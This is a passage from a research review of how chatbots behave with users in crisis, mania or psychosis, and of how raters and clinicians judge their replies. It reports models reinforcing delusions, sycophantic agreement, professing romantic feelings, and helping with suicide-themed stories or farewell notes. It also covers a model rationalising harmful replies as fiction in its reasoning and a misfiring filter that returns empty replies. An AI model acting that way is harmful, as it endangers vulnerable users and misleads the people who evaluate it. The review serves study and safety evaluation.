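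The effects on the average person were small or absent. The most worrying result from Fang and colleagues is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting point. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused the heavy use. The fall in average loneliness is also hard to interpret, because everyone used a chatbot and holidays or the season might explain it.

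Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence of cause, because they assigned the longer break at random. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks also saw more people in person, and some turned to friends or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the break, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, though only 442 of the 625 answered that survey. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result has little to do with companionship. It also may not apply to severely isolated people, who might have nobody else to ask.

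Evidence about committed users of AI companions is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with people. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, so the result may partly reflect that people whose friendships are already failing are more likely to keep using one.

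None of the trials set out to recruit severely isolated people. In Fang and colleagues' study, more than half the participants were married or in a relationship, and participants used ChatGPT for an average of just over five minutes a day. Someone who talks to a chatbot for most of the night could fare much better or much worse.

### What people like now and how they fare later

Even so, the trials can test an assumption behind user feedback, that people tend to like what is good for them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking a chatbot separately from wanting more of it. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the colder ones more so.

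By contrast, people were sadder about parting from the relationship-seeking versions, and that difference grew over the month. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that a relationship-seeking chatbot produces one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations are also emotional. This pattern is far from a diagnosis of addiction. But a developer who collected ratings only on the first day would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm version later, and would miss the attachment.

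People who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Comparing both groups with people who had talked to it only once suggests that the political conversations helped somewhat and the emotional ones did not. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation studies.

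Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar split. After each session, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than those who had talked to the neutral one. Over the three weeks, they became less satisfied with their real social interactions, although they spent as much time with other people as before. The difference was a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. It was no larger among people with weaker social ties, so this trial provides no evidence that isolated users are especially sensitive to sycophancy.

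Developers could ask users whether a reply helped instead of whether they liked it, which might remove some of the reward for warmth but leave the reward for agreement. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people did not rate the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones, and their helpfulness ratings did not drift as their engagement ratings did. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants also rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

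Asking users later also has problems. Luettgau and colleagues went back to people after two to three weeks and asked whether a chatbot's personal advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, but the same was true of people who had followed a chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies. Without that comparison group, a developer would have credited the personal advice with a benefit that any pleasant conversation might have produced. Han and colleagues add that slow signals, such as whether a user stays with the service, are much harder to predict from a single reply.

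### The case for listening to users

Still, a developer who ignored users would lose information that nobody else has. A suicidal user can report how it felt to be given a list of telephone numbers, and a user who was merely excited can report that gentle concern felt insulting. Users also complain when they realise that a chatbot has led them to act against their values, as the Claude ratings showed. Luettgau and colleagues also found some benefit from giving the chatbot personal details about the user. People whose chatbot had these details were slightly more likely to follow its advice and reported slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than people whose chatbot had none.

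A chatbot's mistakes can also do more harm when it has access to personal details. In one study, about three quarters of the people who received personal advice followed it, and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. Automated checks found very little harmful advice and blocked it before anyone read it, so participants were mostly safe following the chatbot. Following advice this readily would be dangerous for someone whose chatbot had learned to please them.

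Overriding what users say they want also raises a moral objection. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, or roughly 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026). Some may have been emotionally reliant on it, but preferring a warm chatbot doesn't prove that someone is ill. A company that takes away an adult's main source of comfort for their own good should have strong evidence that it harms them. The trials so far have mostly found small average effects, in people who were not especially isolated.

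The preference for agreement is also common. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many of them may therefore have known what they were choosing, although three exchanges with each chatbot gave them little chance to discover what weeks of use would be like.

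Users' ratings deserve the most trust when users can see what went wrong by the time they rate, as with a misread question, a needless refusal or a condescending tone. They deserve much less when the reply has strengthened the belief or mood that shapes the user's judgment of it. A person with a delusion might also give a thumbs-down because the chatbot correctly declined to agree. A developer could therefore use a thumbs-down as a reason to examine the conversation without automatically training against the reply.

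## How chatbots behave with users in crisis, mania or psychosis

If the reward used to train a chatbot is wrong for tail users, such as people in crisis, the chatbot will probably give them bad replies. Researchers can check for this without access to the reward model, but testing a chatbot on people in crisis could hurt them. Most researchers therefore have one language model play the user and another grade the chatbot's replies.

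### Delusions and mania before and after 2025

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated suicidal, psychotic or manic users and 77 variants of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

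GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 69% to 82% of conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, depending on the model. They almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, and they more often helped the user reach other people.

Transluce tested the older models through the API, the interface for software developers, because the companies no longer offer them in their consumer apps. People who used those apps in 2025 may have received better or worse replies than Transluce did. Where Transluce could compare the app with the API, chatbots were not generally safer in the app, apart from its banners listing crisis services.

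Many of the remaining failures occur when the user asks for help with a task. Recent models still help write a story about suicide when the details suggest that the story is about the user, and a few help with a farewell note. According to Axios's *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), models increasingly advise the user to seek support and supply the harmful material in the same reply. A rater would rightly prefer such a reply to the harmful material alone, and the reward model would learn to favour replies that combine harmful material with advice to seek support.

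Tests based on real conversations show a less steady improvement. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the chat logs of 18 people who reported that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, for instance through delusional thinking. They took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to about 20 messages long, and had other models write a new reply at each point where the original chatbot had answered. Replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, 32.3% of the time. The rate rose to about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

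### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

Chatbots now seldom say anything dangerous to a user who is openly suicidal, but they often leave out something useful. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on the 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in *DistressBench*. They work at Scale AI, which supplied some of the InstructGPT raters. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. They also revised a separate marking scheme for each conversation, which a language model had drafted. VERA-MH, a similar test, uses one scheme for all its conversations. Three AI judges marked each model's final reply in *DistressBench*.

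The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. The clinicians' reference replies met 98.7%, but the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the marking scheme. The next table breaks the scores down by what the criteria required.

| What the criteria asked for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
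| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to usable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did well when they needed to hold back, but worse when they needed to do something. The last row matters least because the language model that drafted the marking schemes included a disclaimer criterion in every one. Scores also hardly changed with urgency, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when they were already acting.

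In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about help, such as naming the right crisis service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed criterion and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. This implies that models offered no such route in about 2% of the crises they fully recognised.

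The ranking of models is less reliable than the overall pattern. Longer replies tended to meet more criteria, and adjusting for length moved the top model from first to seventh.

### Mania and psychosis compared with open suicidal thoughts

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison across conditions. Its method, SIM-VAIL, uses simulated users, each with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or planning something risky. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine models, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. An AI judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

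Scores were highest (worst) for psychosis and mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst.

Depression differs from a suicidal crisis, however, and the researchers had told their simulated users not to ask directly for self-harm instructions. Tests of suicidal users suggest that how openly they express their risk matters a good deal. Axios's *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-plays about suicide. Models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases. Transluce's results were similar. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, but some still reinforced delusions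 or mania in a third of conversations.

Those two rates measure failures of different severity. Endorsing suicide is flagrant, whereas a chatbot can reinforce mania by being a little too enthusiastic. Still, chatbots probably behave worse with manic and psychotic users than with openly suicidal ones. Anyone who reads a plain statement of suicidal intent knows that the usual idea of a helpful reply no longer applies, but a manic user's business plan doesn't make that obvious.

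Chatbots often encouraged SIM-VAIL's manic users even though the users showed urgency, inflated confidence and a reduced need for sleep, so a hidden mental state cannot fully explain the encouragement.

### What happens in long conversations

Raters rarely see very long conversations, partly because judging a late message properly requires reading everything before it. Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving GPT-5.4 more of the original conversation before it replied. With an extra 350 messages, the share of replies to suicidal thoughts that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

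One possible reason is that a longer history contains more bad replies for the model to copy. Even after Moore and colleagues accounted for this, 100 extra messages raised delusion-linked behaviour by about 4 percentage points. They also raised relationship-building behaviour, such as professing romantic feelings, by about 6 points and made the model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. But an earlier chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had written the replies in those histories. A conversation held entirely with GPT-5.4 might never have reached that point.

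In SIM-VAIL the chatbots wrote all their own replies, and concerning behaviour still increased as conversations went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis. Part of the increase may come from the simulated user, which was trying to provoke a failure and could adjust its approach. To test how much the chatbot's own words mattered, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Replies over the next five exchanges scored about 0.4 points lower. One bad reply therefore makes further bad replies more likely, but correcting it does not fix the rest of the conversation.

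Rein and colleagues also collected 20 much longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which red-teamers tried to elicit violations from a small Gemini model. They recorded violations in 18 of the 20. Sycophancy was the most common, and the model reinforced psychosis in ten conversations.

404 Media reported on tests with a user who showed signs of delusion, in which the safest chatbots, Claude and the newest GPT model, became more cautious as the conversation went on. Long conversations therefore don't have to make a chatbot less safe. This makes sense because a long conversation can reveal warning signs that are missing from a single message. A resignation letter, for example, is more concerning if the user mentioned a few days earlier that they weren't sleeping.

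Paying people to judge every reply in a long conversation may not teach a chatbot this caution. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label safety turn by turn, the clinicians' agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Their kappa for the final replies of the same conversations was 0.64.

### How realistic the simulated users are

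A chatbot may fail with a simulated user and do well with a real one, or the reverse. Transluce had unusually good material for reducing this risk, because OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real conversations from a set period and sent it anonymised patterns, though not the conversations themselves. Transluce used these patterns to make its simulated users write more like real people. It has also released a dataset describing how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

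That dataset covers conversations on mental health topics, so it might not include a manic user who talks only about a business plan. Raters are most likely to misread this kind of user.

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians how realistic their simulated exchanges were. The clinicians thought 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial. But a clinician can judge whether a message sounds like mania without knowing how often manic people send such messages to a chatbot.

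For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 reported cases in which chatbot use had contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. They used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios by varying the person's age, gender, income and circumstances. They then tested four models on every scenario. An AI judge rated 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely.

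The 37% does not measure how often the replies caused harm, because the user's messages followed a script of worsening symptoms however good the replies were. The judge did not see the earlier conversation. GPT-5 generated the scenarios and was also one of the four models tested.

| Test | Who supplied the user's messages | Length of a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | A language model playing one of 157 users | About 20 messages on average |
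| Weilnhammer and colleagues | A language model trying to provoke a failure | Up to 10 exchanges |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Scripts based on 18 reported cases | About 18 exchanges on average |
| Rein and colleagues, main test | Clinicians and crisis counsellors | 1 to 5 exchanges |
| Moore and colleagues, main test | Real users, replayed | Up to 20 messages |

Harmful conversations can be far longer than the simulated ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people whose logs contain about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, similar to the simulations, but the average was about 82, so some must have been very long.

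The beliefs in those logs also differ from the usual picture of psychosis. Nine people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and nine logs included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Only three people felt that someone was watching them, whereas SIM-VAIL's psychotic user expects threats and hidden intentions. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues point out in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) that the AI itself often becomes the object of the delusion, sometimes in people with no psychiatric history. A simulated user who arrives with a fixed delusion about the neighbours cannot reproduce a delusion that forms around the AI.

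Replaying real chat logs makes a test realistic, but the user's next message does not respond to the new chatbot's reply. A real person might have calmed down or left after a better answer.

All these tests also concentrate on hard cases. The University of Oxford warns that SIM-VAIL's results do not estimate how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use. Transluce's figures of 2% to 36% need the same caution, since many of its users were deliberately difficult. The tests are more useful for comparing models and situations than for estimating how many people come to harm.

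### Other causes of bad replies

Some bad behaviour probably has nothing to do with raters. One model in *DistressBench* returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues blame a safety filter that reacts to the wrong signal.

The text a model first learns from is another possible cause. It includes stories about machines that become conscious, spiritual revelations and conspiracy theories, and a chatbot that tells a user it has become conscious may be continuing such a story. But later training or product decisions seem more likely to explain why OpenAI's models went from 32% to 50% and then to 16% on Moore and colleagues' measure, because the company would probably have had to change the initial text drastically to cause swings of this size.

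*When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) also places most of the problem after this first stage. Tahseen, a psychiatrist in Britain's National Health Service, borrows the clinical term "collusion", which means accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, what relatives say or the known pattern of an illness. By analogy, a training process counts as collusion if nobody has assessed how reliable its human input is, the process rewards agreement with that input, and nothing corroborates it. Tahseen finds the analogy weakest for the original training text, where nobody rewards agreement and textbooks sit alongside distorted accounts, and strongest for preference data and the chatbot's conversations with users.

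Tahseen's argument fits the resignation letter well, since the rater cannot check the user's account, but it is conceptual and offers no measurements. It also groups users and raters as sources of unassessed input, although they can go wrong in different ways. A user with a delusion believes the account, while a rater can doubt it and may still prefer the agreeable reply.

General sycophancy could produce these failures without any problem specific to users in crisis, mania or psychosis. When Weilnhammer and colleagues analysed 13 risk scores together, a single dimension explained 62% of the variation. Chatbots that were more sycophantic also tended to reinforce users' delusions, help with risky actions and give replies of lower therapeutic quality.

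Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots' behaviour towards them was significantly less concerning. This difference could arise without a fault specific to vulnerable users. Agreeing with a healthy person's plan is usually harmless, so a chatbot could agree equally often with both groups and still receive a much better score for the healthy one.

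If sycophancy is the cause, the problem may still come from preference data, but not from the difference between raters and the users most affected, because Cheng and colleagues found that people discussing their own quarrels also prefer replies that agree with them.

Chatbots may also give harmful replies because they treat the conversation as role-play. Moore and colleagues read the written reasoning of a large Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that it frequently justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or metaphor. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love had brought it to life. Such reasoning may not show what caused the reply. If it does, the model may have learned the habit from raters who mistook messages from frightened users for fiction.

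The weakening of safeguards in long conversations is partly an alternative to the rater explanation and partly a form of it. If raters judge mostly short conversations, long ones are under-represented, a coverage error that changing the raters would not fix. A general rise in sycophancy does not seem to explain the effect of length, because Moore and colleagues detected no such rise after allowing for the earlier replies, although delusion-linked behaviour did rise.

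Product features may also affect how a chatbot behaves. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o write new replies, it showed delusion-linked behaviour 50.3% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Much of that gap arises because the researchers had picked stretches of conversation where the original replies were bad, so new replies were likely to look better. But the original chatbot may also have had standing instructions and memories of earlier conversations that the test left out.

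### What the models themselves prefer

One experiment in *DistressBench* comes closer to the training signal. Rein and colleagues paired replies that had failed a criterion with replies that met it. They asked the model that had written the failed reply which of the two was better to send, without mentioning the criterion. Separately, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. The experiment covered 22 models and 3,922 failed criteria.

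For 85% of the marks the models lost, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not rate it as the better message. For only 4%, it could not tell the two replies apart. The models often defended their omissions, especially of crisis services or other practical help.

The models therefore seem to have a different standard from the clinicians', as label error would produce. But the experiment doesn't show that this standard came from raters, or whether the clinicians' version would have helped the user more. The models may also partly have been favouring a familiar style, since they preferred the alternative 34.0% of the time when it came from another model, compared with 10.4% when it came from a clinician.

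### What the improvement since 2025 implies

The fall from 69–82% to 2–36% in Transluce's tests took little more than a year from the release of Claude Opus 4. Developers evidently did not need manic or psychotic raters to achieve it. This counts against the strongest claim about raters, that training on the judgements of calm outsiders must produce a chatbot that fails the users its replies affect most.

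Raters may still have contributed to the earlier failures, even though chatbots have since improved. OpenAI attributes part of its improvement to work with clinicians, and developers have also revised their written rules and changed their models in other ways. Developers can use targeted training to correct a biased reward in the cases they check and leave the bias in place elsewhere. The remaining failures, in requests for stories and farewell notes, fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with a simpler one, that such requests are hard to judge because most people who make them are not in crisis.

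Improvement was not automatic either. Newer models in SIM-VAIL were generally safer than older ones from the same company, but Grok was an exception.

The differences among the newest models may be more informative than the average improvement. One model reinforces delusions or mania in 2% of conversations and another in 36%. Every developer's raters are presumably outsiders who are mostly well while they work, and a mismatch with users in crisis that all developers share cannot by itself explain that gap. The mismatch could still have given all the models a similar problem, which some developers have since corrected much better than others.

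## Clinicians and people with lived experience as judges

If ordinary raters misread distress, developers can hire people who understand it better, and most have turned to clinicians. A psychiatrist knows that sleeping three hours a night for a week is a common sign of mania, and so may choose the cautious reply to the resignation letter when another rater would not. But clinicians can correct label errors only if they agree on which reply is better, and studies have found very different levels of agreement.

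### OpenAI's clinician programme

The more than 170 specialists who worked on ChatGPT in 2025 came from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies, rated safety, analysed replies and advised on the general approach. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's "taxonomies", detailed guides to each type of sensitive conversation and the replies the company does and doesn't want.

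OpenAI released the resulting version of GPT-5 on 3 October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists had compared it with older models by reviewing more than 1,800 replies. Automated graders also scored it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

| Difficult conversations about | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
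|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The automated scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own definitions, as does the company's estimate that replies falling short of the desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. A chatbot could comply perfectly with a mistaken definition. The clinicians' ratings are more independent, although the clinicians were working with OpenAI, whose model they judged.

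The rise from 27% to 92% probably also exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A model will do badly on a test made from such cases, and almost any change to the model would raise the score somewhat.

In the test on psychosis and mania, non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, whereas clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies. The baselines differ, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. But a developer that trains a model on its own taxonomies and then grades it against them should expect those grades to show more improvement than clinicians' ratings do.

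The clinicians' figure also doesn't show how many bad replies remain. If they had objected to 50 of every 100 replies from GPT-4o, they would still object to about 30 after a 39% reduction.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, which would put 71% to 77% about 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and the same results would be only 9% to 28% of the way. OpenAI's percentages could therefore reflect either moderate or very poor agreement.

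### What other developers do

Anthropic trains Claude for these conversations with human preference data and with data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts advise on what Claude should and shouldn't do. The company has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering guidance from clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with suicidal thoughts.

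One of Anthropic's tests illustrates how ordinary users' preferences can conflict with a delusional user's needs. The company had its models take over old conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had trained to push back, corrected course in 37% of them, compared with 10% for the larger Opus 4.5. Anthropic had found that so much pushback could feel excessive to users, and had reduced it in Opus 4.5. People who find pushback excessive in testing are probably not delusional, so this change may have suited most users but made the model worse for a few. In tests that began a new conversation, however, Opus 4.5 encouraged delusions far less than its predecessor.

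*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared the policies that AI companies had published by February 2026. The companies mostly agreed on offering crisis resources but differed on what else to do. ChatGPT suggested grounding exercises, which direct a frightened person's attention to their surroundings, while Google's policy was to redirect the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Its entries for Google, Meta and xAI describe filters, banners and prohibited uses, and do not mention clinicians judging replies.

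OpenAI has since given clinicians other work. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop, covering everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. Clinicians also helped OpenAI decide when ChatGPT should write a safety summary of a conversation and how long it should take that summary into account. These summaries could help with hidden states in a way that better ratings cannot, because they give the chatbot information missing from the current message.

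### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how much psychiatrists agree. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania, eating disorders and ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2 generated 360 replies.

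Three psychiatrists practised using the marking scheme together for 90 minutes, then worked alone. They scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, the severity of potential harm, and "boundaries" (how clearly the chatbot set out its limits).

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

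Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Reliability is 1 if the spread comes entirely from differences between replies, and 0 if none of it does. Reliability falls when one rater is stricter than the others about everything, or when scoring is inconsistent.

The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. By convention, reliability below 0.40 is poor. For all eight qualities together it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between replies.

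Averaging the scores of more raters gives a steadier result. With three psychiatrists, the reliability of the average ranged from 0.22 for boundaries to 0.56. If other psychiatrists varied as much as these three, averaging the scores of 32 would raise reliability even for boundaries to 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent. But Jafari and colleagues object that an average of incompatible standards may match no psychiatrist's idea of a good reply, and a larger panel would not solve this.

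They emphasise that disagreement was greatest over suicide and self-harm. For replies that might support suicidal thoughts, scores differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by 0.598 points on average, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The figure was 0.602 for replies that might reinforce hallucinations and 0.564 for those that might go along with delusions. The main breakdown has no figure for mania. Agreement was therefore low for most of the tail users this report covers, though the difference between suicide and ADHD was only about 0.14 points.

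### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist and found three different ideas of what a good reply should do.

The first psychiatrist prioritized safety and asked about every reply, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that avoided harm usually scored well even if it did little else. This psychiatrist gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19.

The second, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A cold or generic reply could fail by driving someone away, even if its contents were safe.

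The third psychiatrist gave the lowest scores, averaging 3.64, and was concerned that the same reply might suit one culture and be wrong in another. Since a chatbot cannot identify who is reading, the psychiatrist wanted each reply to remind users explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and the psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. The first psychiatrist thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the first had given a 4.

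Suppose an AI could reply to a suicidal user either by giving only a helpline or by asking what has happened and keeping the person talking. One psychiatrist might prefer the helpline reply because it contains little that could do harm, and another might prefer the questions. Google's and OpenAI's policies differ in much the same way.

The psychiatrists also had to guess who the user was. One of them said the same reply might be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and two raters might imagine different people. For the resignation letter, one expert could picture a manic patient and another a tired new parent, and both could choose correctly for the person they had in mind. They would disagree because neither could see the user's actual state, and more clinical training would not change that.

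### How much of the disagreement would reach a reward model

The low reliability overstates the problem for preference data in one respect, because some of it arose from one psychiatrist being stricter than another. A strict rater marks down both replies in a pair and may still prefer the same one as a lenient rater. Jafari and colleagues did not ask the psychiatrists to choose between replies. The psychiatrists might well disagree on such choices, though, because the relationship between their scores for different qualities varied. The second psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.90, while the third's were almost unrelated, at 0.05.

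The replies may also have been too similar. If four competent chatbots mostly write acceptable replies, raters have little real difference to agree on, and reliability falls even when their scores are close. On average, the scores were only about half a point from the mean.

The evidence that the psychiatrists disagreed is stronger than the evidence that they held three settled outlooks. Each psychiatrist scored each reply once, so the study cannot show how consistently they would have scored the same reply, and they explained their standards only after scoring. The paper also describes the harm scales in two opposite ways, saying in one place that 5 is the best score and in another that higher scores mean more harm. The third psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 on both harm scales, which could mean that nearly every reply seemed dangerous or that hardly any did.

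Three people cannot represent psychiatry. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The split suggests the three were not unusual, but the poll was informal and took place at a talk about experts disagreeing.

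Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American diagnostic manual in which chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. Psychiatrists are unlikely to agree more about a single message from a stranger.

### Why clinicians agreed about VERA-MH

Another group of clinicians did agree. VERA-MH is a public test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, from the American mental health company Spring Health. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six of the company's clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. The simulated users ranged from no risk to immediate danger.

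The clinicians worked through 30 specific items, which produced a rating on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and observing the limits of AI. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, and not relevant. One seriously harmful behaviour was enough for the worst rating.

Any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time. Because the four ratings were used fairly evenly, they would agree only about 28% of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.77. An AI judge using the same items reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating. Depending on the model, AI judges missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' majority ratings of high potential for harm.

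| | OpenAI | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 3 psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks | 6 psychologists and therapists at one company |
| What they judged | More than 1,800 replies | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Form of judgement | Desirable or undesirable | Eight scales from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, based on 30 items |
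| Agreement | 71–77%, including chance | 0.087–0.295 | 0.77 |

The gap more likely comes from the marking scheme, the length of what the clinicians judged, and the choice of clinicians. The choice of statistic does not explain it, because Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, and it was only 0.15 overall.

The marking scheme probably matters most. Jafari and colleagues asked how good a reply was at something, whereas many VERA-MH items covered whether the chatbot had done a particular thing, such as ask directly about suicidal thoughts. VERA-MH also settled in advance the question that had most divided the psychiatrists, by counting it as suboptimal if a chatbot never reminds the user that it is an AI. The first psychiatrist in the other study could apply that rule while thinking it unnecessary. High agreement therefore shows that clinicians can apply Spring Health's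 standard consistently, but not that they would all have chosen it.

A list can also leave out most of what makes a reply good. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises* reports on a study that used a shorter list. Four clinicians defined five behaviours, all of which a clumsy reply could show: acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, naming a specific resource and inviting them to keep talking.

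Judging whole conversations may also have helped, because later messages can reveal how much danger the user is in. In the *DistressBench* study, clinicians agreed barely more than chance when judging every turn, but fairly well on final replies. Those final replies were also single replies, so length alone is unlikely to explain the poor result from the three psychiatrists.

The choice of clinicians also made agreement more likely. Bentley and colleagues warn that clinicians at the same company may share its culture and approach to risk, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different outlooks. The VERA-MH clinicians were also trained and received feedback after every 30 conversations. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, where clinicians have established guidelines on what to ask, and its conversations included many clear failures for raters to agree on.

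No study has changed one of these factors while holding the others constant. An obvious experiment would be to have Stanford's psychiatrists rate a set of replies with the VERA-MH items and Spring Health's clinicians rate the same replies with the eight scales.

The most common disagreement among clinicians using VERA-MH was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for more than a quarter of all mismatches. A developer that kept only the majority rating would train on these disputed cases as though the clinicians had agreed.

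### What people who have been through a crisis might notice

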